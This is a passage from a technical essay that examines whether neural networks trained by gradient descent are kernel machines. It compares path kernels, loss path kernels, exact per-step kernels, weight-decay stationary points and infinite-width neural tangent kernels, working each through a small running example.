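which doesn't contain x. Removing the intercept from the running example gives the model uvx, whose tangent kernel is 2pxx′. Trained on the same two points for the same time, it has coefficients of 1.41 for (1, 2) and 0.59 for (−1, 0), whatever the query. With the intercept, the kernel has a second term that stays fixed while the first grows, so no common factor comes out.

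In linear models g is constant, as it is in the infinite-width limit of neural networks. Chen and colleagues show that a network trained with a regularised hinge loss follows the same equation as a support vector machine if its tangent kernel stays at its initial value and both start with the same output.

*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) considers a less restrictive case, in which networks start from small weights. Their tangent kernel first changes shape while the loss hardly moves, and afterwards mainly grows in scale. Since little learning happens in the first phase, the trained model is close to a kernel regression with the final tangent kernel. The paper derives this behaviour for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row; uvx is the smallest example. Small starting weights also make f₀ small, which largely removes the bias. The paper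 acknowledges that assuming these two phases may seem overly strict, and nothing guarantees them in an ordinary finite network.

### Domingos's replies

In the remark acknowledging this dependence, Domingos argued that the coefficients still play much the same role as the example weights in a support vector machine, because examples to which the loss is more sensitive during training receive larger coefficients. He added that the query enters the learned part of the model only through kernels. In his seminar slides, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he writes, "Coefficients depend on x, but only through kernels". The next line moves the loss derivative into the kernel, so that every coefficient equals −1 and no longer depends on x.

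The comparison with support vector machines works only where the tangent kernel keeps its sign. At x = −1, the coefficient of 4.04 is more than twice the largest value the negative loss derivative takes. Unlike these coefficients, a support vector machine's weight for each example is the same for every query.

The point about kernels is correct, and the kernel values do restrict the model. If two queries have the same tangent-kernel values with every training example throughout the run, training must change their predictions by the same amount. But this formula requires the query's similarity to each training example throughout training, not just the single value per example that a kernel machine uses.

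Suppose a training run lasts one unit of time, and the negative loss derivative of one training example is 1.5 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. The tangent kernel between this example and query A is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. For query B, it is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. Both queries have a path kernel of 1 with the example, yet the example contributes 1.5 to the prediction for A and 0.5 to the prediction for B. The coefficient has to depend on the query because the path kernel doesn't record when during training the tangent kernel was large.

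### A kernel machine at each moment

Courtois and colleagues identified the model's rate of change at each moment as a kernel machine. This rate of change satisfies the strict definition, with no bias, but the trained model is a sum of many such machines with different kernels. Bell and colleagues call such a sum an ensemble and object that it provides no single kernel to analyse.

The sum has more structure than the word "ensemble" suggests. Let the feature vector Φ(x) be the whole curve of gradients ∇f(x) from time 0 to time T, and define the dot product of two such curves as the integral of their dot products over time. With this definition, Φ(x) · Φ(x′) is exactly the path kernel. The chain rule gives

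f_T(x) − f₀(x) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x) · (dθ/dt) dt

The right-hand side is the dot product of Φ(x) with the velocity of the weights, dθ/dt, which is the same for every query. So the change that training makes is a fixed linear function in the path kernel's feature space. The function's weight vector is the velocity curve, which has a squared length of ∫‖∇L‖² dt. Under gradient flow, this equals the total fall in the training loss, which is 1.77 in the running example.

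A kernel machine's weight vector must also be a linear combination of the training points' feature vectors, with one coefficient for each point, a condition that *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) includes in its definition. Here the coefficients change over time, because the velocity is −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ), so the network fails this condition and is not a kernel machine.

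The objection shows that Domingos's coefficients vary with the test point, but constant coefficients may still exist, as they do in the running example. The trained line, 0.858x + 0.865, equals 0.896 K_path(x, 1) − 0.032 K_path(x, −1) at every x, because the two path-kernel functions can be combined into any straight line. But these coefficients don't describe the training history. At x = 2, they attribute about 2.55 to the point (1, 2), which actually contributed 2.304. The theorem doesn't guarantee that constant coefficients exist for a larger model.

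More recent work tends to drop the division. Guo and colleagues note that the coefficients depend on both the training data and the input, and they state Domingos's theorem as the undivided integral. They still call their stochastic version a "kernel-machine representation", although it isn't one under the strict definition. The term "interpolation formula", which they also use in their second-order paper, is more accurate because it implies less.

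### A kernel that depends on the training run

Even if the coefficients were constant, a separate objection would remain, because much of the classical theory needs a kernel chosen in advance. The path kernel depends on the training set, the initial weights and, with random batches, the order of the data. The strict definition doesn't forbid this, and Domingos's slides explicitly allow a kernel to be "predefined or learned". Incudini and colleagues separately prove that the path kernel is still a valid kernel when the training data determine the path.

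Changing one label in the running example shows how strongly the path kernel can depend on the labels. If the second training point is (−1, 2) instead of (−1, 0), the best fit is a flat line, and the slope shrinks during training instead of growing. The path kernel changes from 0.925xx′ + 1 to 0.168xx′ + 1. The similarity between the two training inputs, 1 and −1, rises from 0.075 to 0.832, although neither input has changed. The path kernel partly measures whether training had to give two inputs different outputs. It would therefore be circular to explain the model's similar outputs at 1 and −1 by their high similarity under the path kernel, since that similarity is high partly because their labels agree.

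The initial weights matter even when the initial predictions are the same. Both u = v = √0.1 and u = 1, v = 0.1 give the line 0.1x, but the initial tangent kernel is 0.2xx′ + 1 for the first and 1.01xx′ + 1 for the second.

The path kernel and its coefficients also depend on how long training runs. As Incudini and colleagues point out, if training converges quickly and then continues, the late and nearly identical tangent kernels outweigh the earlier ones. In the running example, the path kernel divided by the training time is 0.925xx′ + 1 at T = 1 and 1.885xx′ + 1 at T = 10. The coefficient of (1, 2) diverges at the query −1.08 for T = 1 and at −0.53 for T = 10.

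A classic bound on how well kernel machines generalise, which *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* takes as background, shows why the theory doesn't carry over directly. The bound concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on n inputs. For functions whose norm is at most B in the space of a fixed kernel, the complexity is at most

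(B / n) √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ))

Suppose that someone chooses the kernel after seeing the labels. Let h be a function that equals the correct label at every training input, and let K(x, x′) = h(x) h(x′). This is a valid kernel, and K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1 for every example. The class with B = 1 contains h, so it can match every training label, even if the labels are random. But with 10,000 examples the formula gives 0.01, which suggests that the class can hardly fit random labels. The bound is correct for a fixed kernel, but this kernel changes with the labels.

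Gradient descent doesn't allow the kernel to be chosen this freely. But the path kernel still depends on the labels, so a valid bound has to account for all the kernels that different training sets could have produced.

The blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) overlooks both objections. Kernel ridge regression minimises squared error plus a penalty on the norm, using a fixed kernel. The post argues that, by Domingos's theorem, much of this method's theory applies to deep learning, even for networks whose internal features change a great deal during training. But that theory assumes coefficients that solve a single linear system, (K + λI)a = y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Domingos's coefficients differ from query to query, so they do not solve such a system, and K is unknown until training ends.

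## Four ways to fix the coefficients, and what each costs

The four constructions below all write the path-kernel formula with fixed coefficients. Each one either restricts the training or gives up a true kernel, a constant bias or a sum that gives the model's prediction.

### Moving the loss derivative into the kernel

The first repair leaves out Domingos's multiply-and-divide step and treats each example's whole integral as a similarity:

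K_loss(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

Domingos calls this the loss-weighted path kernel. The trained model is then f₀(x) − Σᵢ K_loss(x, xᵢ), and every coefficient is −1. This is only a relabelling, because any sum with one term per training example has coefficients of −1 once we call the negative of each term a kernel value. The relabelling is useful only if K_loss is a true kernel.

K_loss is not a true kernel in the running example, f(x) = uvx + c trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1. K_loss(1, 1) is −1.637, but a true kernel can't be negative when its two inputs are equal. K_loss is also not symmetric. With −1 as the query and 1 as the training input, its value is −0.303, because the updates from (1, 2) raised the prediction at −1 by 0.303. With the roles swapped, it is 0.014, because the updates from (−1, 0) lowered the prediction at 1 by 0.014. The values differ because the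 integral uses the loss derivative of the training example, and the errors at (1, 2) were much larger. K_loss is undefined for two unlabelled queries, because neither has a loss derivative.

In their 2021 paper on support vector machines, Chen and colleagues remove the negative values by splitting the loss derivative into its sign and its size. The sign becomes the coefficient and the size stays in the integral:

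aᵢ = −sign(ℓ′ᵢ(0)), K(x, xᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ |ℓ′ᵢ(t)| K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

This works only if each loss derivative keeps its sign throughout training. The hinge and logistic losses guarantee that, since neither pushes a prediction away from its label. Squared error doesn't, because a prediction can overshoot its target. In the running example, the loss derivative of (−1, 0) starts at −0.10, passes through zero at t = 0.07 and is positive for the rest of the run. The theorem would use the derivative's initial sign to give this point a coefficient of +1, and so a contribution of +0.019 at x = 1, but the actual contribution is −0.014.

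The theorem also covers a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of W, the weights of the last layer. The output is linear in W, so the dot product of W with the output's gradient in W is f itself, and the prediction obeys

df(x)/dt = −λf(x) − Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

Multiplying by e^(λt) and integrating gives

f_T(x) = e^(−λT) f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ(T−t)) ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The penalty therefore discounts early updates and shrinks the initial model. With λ = 0.1 and T = 50, less than 1% of f₀ is left. Applying the discount to each example's own term is tidier than adding the penalty's whole effect to the bias, as Domingos does.

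Using the absolute value of the loss derivative doesn't make the function symmetric. Bell and colleagues object that the weight |ℓ′ᵢ| depends on xᵢ, which is only one of the two inputs, so a constant sign is not enough to produce a kernel. The 2021 paper is inconsistent on this point. According to a remark after the theorem, the function is a valid kernel only while |ℓ′ᵢ| is constant, as in early training with the hinge loss. Yet the function is treated as valid in the appendix proof because it is a non-negative sum of positive definite kernels. That argument would hold if the weights were the same for every pair of inputs, but they change with the training example.

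The asymmetry matters because a function that isn't symmetric has no feature map, and so no function space or norm. The paper uses the theorem to compute a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. But the classical bound it applies assumes a true kernel.

### One exact kernel machine per training step

The exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues starts from the steps that training actually takes. In step s, gradient descent moves the weights in a straight line from θ_s to θ_{s+1}. The query's gradient changes along this line. The training examples' gradients do not, because gradient descent computes them once, at θ_s, and uses them for the whole step. Let ḡ_s(x) be the average of the query's gradient over the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in the prediction is exactly

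f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ(s) ḡ_s(x) · ∇f_s(xᵢ)

In the running example, the first step has size 0.1. It increases both u and v by 18% and raises the prediction at x = 2 by 0.2785. The first-order formula uses the tangent kernel at the start of the step, which is 0.2xx′ + 1 for a query x and a training input x′, and gives a rise of 0.272. Averaging the query's gradient over the step changes the kernel to 0.218xx′ + 1. The predicted rise is then 0.1 × (1.9 × 1.436 + 0.1 × 0.564) = 0.2785, which equals the actual rise.

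This function also treats its two inputs differently, because it averages only one of their gradients. Bell and colleagues restore the symmetry by adding a flag to every input that marks whether it is a training point. The feature map uses the gradient at the start of the step for training points and follows the gradient along the whole step for other inputs. The kernel is the dot product of two such features, averaged over the step, so it is symmetric and positive semi-definite.

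The drawback is that a single input has two feature vectors, one as a training point and one as a query. In the first step of the running example, the similarity of the input 1 to itself is 1.200 using two training vectors, 1.218 using one of each, and 1.238 using two query vectors. These differences shrink to zero as the step size does.

The coefficient of example i in step s is −ηℓ′ᵢ(s), which doesn't depend on the query. The trained model is exactly the sum of one kernel machine per step. The ten-step run becomes ten kernel machines with twenty coefficients, and together they give the true prediction of 2.650 at x = 2, where the first-order sum gave 2.569. The construction extends to random batches, changing step sizes and some schemes that reuse earlier gradients, because the weight change is still a sum of terms from individual training examples.

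Bell and colleagues point out that the kernel isn't unique, because changing the weights from θ_s to θ_{s+1} one coordinate at a time is as valid as moving along a straight line and gives the same outputs.

#### Reducing the sum to a single machine

A sum of kernel machines with different kernels is a single kernel machine if the coefficients are the same at every step, because the kernels then add up. Bell and colleagues obtain constant coefficients for classifiers by treating the log-softmax, which turns a network's scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss of an example is then the negative of one output, the log-probability of the correct class, so the loss derivative is −1 for that output and 0 for all the others throughout training.

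The prediction error hasn't gone away. Suppose that a two-class network computes a score g and gives an example's correct class the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The loss is −ln q, and we can take any of three quantities as the model's output:

| Output | Loss derivative | Gradient of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Score g | −(1 − q) | ∇g |
| Probability q | −1/q | q(1 − q)∇g |
| Log-probability ln q | −1 | (1 − q)∇g |

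The product of the last two columns is −(1 − q)∇g in every row, so the example moves the weights the same way whichever output we choose. Taking the log-probability moves the error 1 − q out of the coefficient and into the gradient. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.99 during training, the coefficient stays the same while the factor in front of ∇g falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Every example now has the same coefficient, so the coefficients don't show which examples mattered. Bell and colleagues remark that nearly all the information the network uses is in the kernel.

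The proof of the reduction, in the paper's appendix, needs a correction. It treats each output separately and gives an example the coefficient for the output in question, which is zero for the log-probability of any class other than the example's own. But training on an example of class B also lowers the log-probability of class A for similar inputs, and a zero coefficient leaves this out. A later part of the same appendix, on several classes, handles this properly. For each pair of inputs it uses a square matrix that contains the dot products between the gradients of every output at one input and every output at the other. The corrected formula for the log-probability of class k is

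f_k(x) = b + η Σᵢ Σ_s K_s((x, k), (xᵢ, yᵢ))

where yᵢ is the class of example i and K_s compares the gradient of output k at x with the gradient of output yᵢ at xᵢ. This is a kernel machine with equal coefficients, but its kernel compares pairs of an input and a class instead of inputs alone. The theorem as printed also multiplies by the coefficient twice, once inside the kernel and once in front of it. The appendix multiplies by it once, which is correct.

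Bell and colleagues keep b constant by starting the last layer at zero. With C classes, b is then −ln C, or −2.30 for ten classes. As a side effect, the hidden layers don't change in the first step, because their gradients are multiplied by the last layer's weights, which are still zero.

For squared error, the sum doesn't reduce to a single kernel machine in this way. An attempt in the appendix to rearrange it into a kernel fails, and the paper leaves open which other conditions would allow a single machine. For most regression models, this fix therefore gives only a separate kernel machine for each step. Even for classifiers, computing the kernel requires the weights from every step, a gradient for every training example at each step, and a numerical integral within each step for every query.

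### A kernel between losses

K_loss is asymmetric because it contains the loss derivative of only one of the two examples. Including both makes it symmetric, but the formula then describes the loss on the query instead of the model's prediction for it. Chen, Huang and colleagues developed this version in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (2023), partly because the kernel in their 2021 paper was valid only in "very limited cases".

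Let z = (x, y) be a query together with its label, and let ℓ(z) be its loss. Under gradient flow on the summed training loss, the chain rule gives

dℓ(z)/dt = ∇ℓ(z) · dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ)

Integrating from 0 to T gives

ℓ_T(z) = ℓ₀(z) − Σᵢ K_LP(z, zᵢ), with K_LP(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′) dt

K_LP, the loss path kernel, is a sum over time of dot products between loss gradients, so it is a true kernel on labelled examples. All coefficients are −1, or −1/n if training minimises the average loss over n examples. The table compares K_LP with K_loss on the two training points of the running example.

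| First example | Second example | K_loss | K_LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | −1.637 | 1.791 |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | 0.014 | −0.024 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | −0.303 | −0.024 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.197 | 0.029 |

The entry −0.024 means that the updates from each training point raised the loss on the other by 0.024 in total. The four values of K_LP add up to 1.77, the total fall in the training loss.

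Computing the kernel now requires a label for the query, and changing that label can reverse every sign. With a target of 3 at x = 2, the updates from (1, 2) lower the query's loss by 3.747 and those from (−1, 0) lower it by 0.085. With a target of 0, the same updates raise the loss by 3.164 and 0.148. The bias is the query's initial loss, which varies by query. The 2023 paper therefore calls the result a "general kernel machine", a term it defines to allow a bias that depends on the input.

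For squared error, we can recover the prediction from the losses under two hypothetical labels, since f(x) = ½ + ℓ(x, 0) − ℓ(x, 1). But subtracting the two formulas gives K_loss(x, xᵢ) back, along with its asymmetry. For cross-entropy, the log-probability of class k is the negative of the loss the query would have if k were its label, so computing this for every class gives the model's complete output without the true label. The result is the gradient-flow version of Bell and colleagues' corrected formula, derived here from the losses. If the last layer starts at zero, the initial loss is ln C for every query, where C is the number of classes, and the bias is constant as well.

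#### Generalisation bounds with a kernel that depends on the data

A bound for a fixed kernel can fail badly if the kernel depends on the labels, as the example with K(x, x′) = h(x) h(x′) in the previous section showed. The 2023 paper deals with this by considering every training set S′ that the data distribution could have produced. Each one leads to its own training path, its own loss path kernel and its own trained model. The bound covers all the resulting loss functions at once, subject to a limit B on their norms. For n training examples, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

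(B / n) √( sup Σᵢ K(zᵢ, zᵢ) + Σ_{i≠j} Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ) )

The supremum is over all possible kernels, and Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of K(zᵢ, zⱼ) across those kernels. For a single fixed kernel, Δ is zero and the bound reduces to the classical one. Otherwise, Δ measures how much the choice of training set can change the kernel.

The label-dependent kernel h(x) h(x′) ranges from −1 to 1 across all possible labellings, so Δ is 1 for every pair. With 10,000 examples and B = 1, the fixed-kernel formula gave 0.01, while the new formula gives 1. This is the largest value possible, which is right for a class that can match any labels.

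Chen and colleagues tested the bound on a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained by gradient flow on 1,000 examples to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They estimated the supremum by training the same network on up to 100 other samples, and their bound came to 0.03. For the same network, a bound based on the size of the weights came to 140.7 and one based on the infinite-width NTK came to 1.44. Both are uninformative because the theory assumes losses between 0 and 1. The 0.03 must be only the complexity part of the new bound, since the theorem adds 0.13 for sampling error at 95% confidence with 1,000 examples. The result also isn't a proven guarantee for that network, because the supremum was estimated from a finite number of samples, although Chen and colleagues argue from extreme value theory that the estimate is close.

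They also chose between network designs using a simplified version that drops the supremum and uses only the kernel from the actual training run. The networks they picked from 100 random candidates, after two passes through the data, went on to reach 93.8% accuracy on average on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 94.4% for the best design in the whole collection. This suggests that the kernel tracks something relevant to generalisation, though the simplified quantity is no longer a bound.

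The successor paper, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025), lists three weaknesses of the earlier bound. Nobody can compute the supremum over infinitely many kernels, the sum of the Δ terms can grow as fast as n², and the calculation needs data beyond the training set. The paper addresses these weaknesses using stability. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained weights, different training sets give similar kernels. When the norm of each example's loss gradient never exceeds G and the loss is convex, replacing one of n examples moves the weights after time T by at most 2GT/n. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, the bound still shrinks as 1/n but can grow exponentially with T.

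Since the kernels stay close together, the main term of the new bound needs only the kernel from the actual run:

Γ = (2/n) √( L(0) − L(T) ) √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖² dt )

where L(0) and L(T) are the average training losses before and after training. The first root is the norm of the learned function in the kernel's space, and the sum under the second is the total similarity of the training examples to themselves. Γ therefore has the same form as the classical fixed-kernel bound. It is small if the loss gradients shrink quickly, and it grows with the share of wrong labels, which keep the gradients large for longer.

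The full bound adds the usual sampling term and a remainder for the differences between kernels. When the training time T is fixed, the remainder falls as n^(−3/4), up to logarithms, so it is negligible for large data sets. For non-convex losses, once T grows faster than the logarithm of √n, the guaranteed remainder is of order √(T/n), the same rate as the worst case for Γ. If T grows in proportion to n, the guaranteed remainder doesn't shrink. In the paper's experiments, which include an 18-layer network trained on all of CIFAR-10, Γ follows the measured generalisation gap well. But the plots omit the remainder, so for long training runs they are evidence of a correlation rather than a guarantee.

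### Weight decay at a stationary point

The fourth repair ignores the path and uses only the point where training stops. It applies to models trained with weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the whole weight vector θ. The model must also be homogeneous in its weights, which means that multiplying all of them by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^κ for some fixed degree κ. A network with ReLU activations, three layers of weights and no biases has degree 3. Differentiating f(αθ, x) = α^κ f(θ, x) with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives Euler's identity:

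θ · ∇f(x) = κ f(x)

At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so

λθ = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇f(x) and applying Euler's identity gives

f(x) = −(1/(λκ)) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K_*(x, xᵢ)

where K_* is the tangent kernel at the final weights. This is a kernel machine in the strict sense. The bias is zero, and the coefficient −ℓ′ᵢ/(λκ) depends only on the final error at example i. The initial model has disappeared, since only the final weights enter the argument.

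Another version penalizes only the last layer. If the weights stop moving, df(x)/dt is zero in the differential equation above, which leaves f(x) = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K_*(x, xᵢ). This version requires the output to be linear in the last layer's weights, but the hidden layers need not be homogeneous. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding limit for a support vector machine, where the kernel is fixed from the start.

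The intercept c stops the running example from being homogeneous, because uv has degree 2 and c has degree 1. Leaving c out of the penalty solves this. The loss derivatives then add up to zero at a stationary point, and c becomes the constant bias. With λ = 0.2, the best fit has u = v = √0.9 and c = 1, so the trained line is 0.9x + 1. Its loss derivatives are −0.1 at (1, 2) and 0.1 at (−1, 0). Dividing by −λκ = −0.4 gives coefficients of 0.25 and −0.25, and the final tangent kernel is 1.8xx′ + 1. The formula gives back the line:

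1 + 0.25(1.8x + 1) − 0.25(−1.8x + 1) = 0.9x + 1

For squared error, the coefficients also solve the equation of kernel ridge regression. Since ℓ′ᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, a model with zero bias satisfies

(K_* + λκI)a = y

where K_* now stands for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The claim in the title of *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression*, the blog post discussed in the previous section, is therefore true of this restricted class of models. But K_* still comes out of the training run, so the classical theory remains unavailable.

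These conditions are hard to meet. Hidden-layer biases, sigmoid activations and most shortcut connections between layers break homogeneity, though the last-layer version works with all of them. Training must also reach a stationary point. If the penalised loss still has a gradient r, the formula omits the term r · ∇f(x)/(λκ), and λ is usually small. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and κ = 2, the omitted term is 5,000 times r · ∇f(x). Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size normally keeps fluctuating around a stationary point, so the omitted term could be large for a real network.

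Without weight decay the formula doesn't apply, but it has a limit as λ goes to zero. In the running example, the errors shrink in proportion to λ, so the coefficients stay at 0.25 and −0.25 while the line approaches x + 1. The prediction at x = 2 is then 3, the sum of the bias, 1, and the shares of (1, 2) and (−1, 0), which are 1.25 and 0.75. Gradient flow without a penalty reaches the same line and the same prediction, but there the path contributions of the two points were 2.808 and −0.008, on top of an initial prediction of 0.2. The shares differ from the path contributions because they reflect how the loss gradients and the penalty balance at the final weights, not how training reached those weights.

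Even at a single stationary point, the shares depend on which weights enter the kernel. With λ = 0.2, the tangent kernel over all the weights gives shares of 1.15 and 0.65 at x = 2. If we instead treat v as the last layer and use only the gradient with respect to v, the kernel is 0.9xx′, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and each point's share is 0.90. Both versions satisfy the strict definition and give identical predictions for every x, so satisfying the definition doesn't determine how much of a prediction belongs to each training example.

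### The four repairs compared

| Repair | Coefficient of example i | True kernel? | Bias | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-weighted path kernel | −1, or ±1 in the 2021 version | Only if the size of the loss derivative is constant | Initial model | Gradient flow; the 2021 version needs loss derivatives that keep their sign |
| Exact path kernel | −ηℓ′ᵢ(s) in step s | Yes, with flagged inputs | Constant if the last layer starts at zero | Finite steps; one machine per step, or a single machine over input–class pairs for cross-entropy |
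| Loss path kernel | −1 | Yes, on labelled examples | Query's initial loss | Gradient flow; gives the query's loss and needs its label |
| Weight decay at a stationary point | −ℓ′ᵢ/(λκ) | Yes | Zero, or an unpenalised intercept | Homogeneous model or linear last layer; training must come to rest |

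## Frozen, final and path-integrated tangent kernels

The weight-decay formula uses the tangent kernel at the end of training, while Domingos's formula uses the tangent kernels from the whole run. Most theory of wide networks uses another kernel, which can be computed before training starts. These kernels are easy to confuse because all are built from dot products of output gradients and are often called "the NTK". The table gives their values in the running example, f(x) = uvx + c trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1.

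| Kernel | Running example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.2xx′ + 1, for a widened version of the model | Architecture and the typical size of the starting weights |
| Initial tangent kernel | 0.2xx′ + 1 | The particular starting weights |
| Final tangent kernel | 1.717xx′ + 1 | The weights that training reaches, and so the data |
| Path kernel | 0.925xx′ + 1 | Every setting of the weights along the way |

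Unlike the other two kernels, the first two don't depend on the training labels, so the classical theory of kernel machines applies to them without changes. Which kernel describes a real network depends on how much its tangent kernel changes during training.

### Why very wide networks keep their kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved two results about fully connected networks whose hidden layers become infinitely wide. First, a finite network's initial tangent kernel is random because its weights are random, but the randomness averages out as the layers widen. In the limit, the kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. Second, the limiting kernel stays constant throughout training.

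Both results rely on a particular scaling. Each layer's weighted sum over n units carries a factor of 1/√n, and the weights themselves start at a typical size that doesn't depend on n. We can see the effect by widening the running example to n pairs of weights:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ uⱼvⱼx + c

Write p for the slope, as before, and A for the average of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over the pairs. The tangent kernel is then Axx′ + 1. Under gradient flow on the same two training points,

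dp/dt = 2A(1 − p)

dA/dt = (8/n) p(1 − p)

The slope changes during training at a speed that doesn't depend on n, but the kernel changes n times more slowly than in the original model. Each weight moves by order 1/√n. All n moves push the slope in the same direction, so together they change it by a finite amount. Their effects on A mostly cancel, because a step that increases one weight's magnitude often decreases another's. Jacot and colleagues describe the same pattern in deep networks, where the change in each hidden unit shrinks with width but the collective change remains significant.

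The next table starts every model from the same line, 0.1x, and the same kernel, 0.2xx′ + 1.

| Pairs n | Coefficient on xx′ at T = 1 | Slope at T = 1 | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.717 | 0.858 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.215 | 0.404 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | 0.397 | 1.66 |
| Kernel held fixed | 0.200 | 0.397 | 1.66 |

Even an infinitely wide network can have a kernel that changes during training. If we divide the sum by n instead of √n and multiply the learning rate for the uⱼ and vⱼ by n to compensate, the factor 1/n disappears from the equation for dA/dt, and a model of any width follows the n = 1 row exactly. Research on infinite-width limits with a changing kernel goes back at least to 2018 work on one-hidden-layer networks, and includes *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), by Lauditi, Bordelon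 and Pehlevan.

For a general network, Jacot and colleagues compute the limiting kernel Θ one layer at a time. They start from the fact that the input to each unit becomes a Gaussian random function in the wide limit. Let Σ_L be the covariance of this function after L layers of weights. Then

Θ_{L+1}(x, x′) = Θ_L(x, x′) Σ̇_{L+1}(x, x′) + Σ_{L+1}(x, x′)

where Σ̇_{L+1} is the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs. The second term comes from training the newest layer and the first from training all the layers below it. In the widened example without its intercept, the activation function is the identity, so Σ̇ is 1. With starting weights of variance 0.1, the two layers contribute 0.1xx′ each, which gives the 0.2xx′ in the tables.

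Their proof of constancy covers any fixed training time, takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth activation function. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, widened all the layers together and gave a rate. They compared a network with its linearised version, which keeps the output gradients at their initial values:

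f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

For squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold, the outputs of the two models differ by at most a constant times 1/√n, however long training continues. The same bound applies to the change in the tangent kernel. The result holds with high probability over the random starting weights, provided the limiting kernel's matrix on the training inputs has no zero eigenvalues, which rules out duplicate inputs.

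### The prediction in closed form

With a frozen kernel and squared loss, we can write down the trained model without running gradient descent. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between the query and those inputs, and r(t) the vector of training errors, prediction minus target. The general equation for df(x)/dt from the derivation of the path-kernel formula, applied to the training inputs, becomes

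dr/dt = −K r, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0)

The matrix exponential splits the errors along the eigenvectors of K and shrinks each part at its own rate, e^(−λt) for eigenvalue λ. For the query,

df(x)/dt = −k(x) · r(t)

Integrating this from 0 to T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(I − e^(−KT))(y − f₀(X))

where y and f₀(X) are the vectors of targets and initial predictions on the training inputs.

In the running example, the frozen kernel gives a matrix K with 1.2 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2 for equal errors at the two points, which are corrected by changing the intercept, and 0.4 for opposite errors, which are corrected by changing the slope. The intercept therefore follows the same curve as in the true run, while the slope follows 1 − 0.9e^(−0.4t). The slope reaches 0.397 at T = 1, compared with 0.858 in the true run, so the prediction at x = 2 is 1.66 instead of 2.58.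 The frozen model would need to train until about T = 4.6 to reach a slope of 0.858.

A frozen kernel also makes the path kernel simple. Integrating a constant over the run multiplies it by the training time, so K_path = T·K. In the infinite-width limit the path kernel is T times the infinite-width NTK. Since the kernel's shape is fixed, Domingos's coefficients don't depend on the query, and each is now an ordinary time average:

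aᵢ = −(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt

In the frozen run the coefficients are 1.174 for (1, 2) and −0.309 for (−1, 0).

These coefficients describe the frozen run accurately but the true run poorly. At x = 2, the examples (1, 2) and (−1, 0) contribute 1.644 and −0.186 in the frozen run, but 2.304 and 0.078 in the true run. The second contribution changes sign because the kernel value between 2 and −1 stays at 0.6 in the frozen run but falls below zero in the true run as the slope grows. If a network's kernel has changed substantially during training, someone who attributes predictions using the initial kernel could therefore report that an example lowered a prediction when it had raised it.

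If training continues until the errors vanish, the exponential disappears from the formula. Jacot and colleagues point out that this leaves kernel ridge regression with a penalty approaching zero, plus a term from the random initial model that is zero at every training input. Two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights therefore agree on the training data but can disagree elsewhere.

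Training with the path kernel divided by T, which is the kernel's average over the run, exactly reproduces the true slope of 0.858 and prediction of 2.58 when that average is held fixed from the start. Training with the final kernel held fixed is too fast and gives a slope of 0.971 and a prediction of 2.81. The averaged kernel works here because the two eigenvectors, one for equal errors and one for opposite errors, stay the same while the kernel changes, so only the total of each eigenvalue over the run matters. In a real network the eigenvectors usually change too, and training with the averaged kernel need not give the same predictions.

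### How far tangent kernels move

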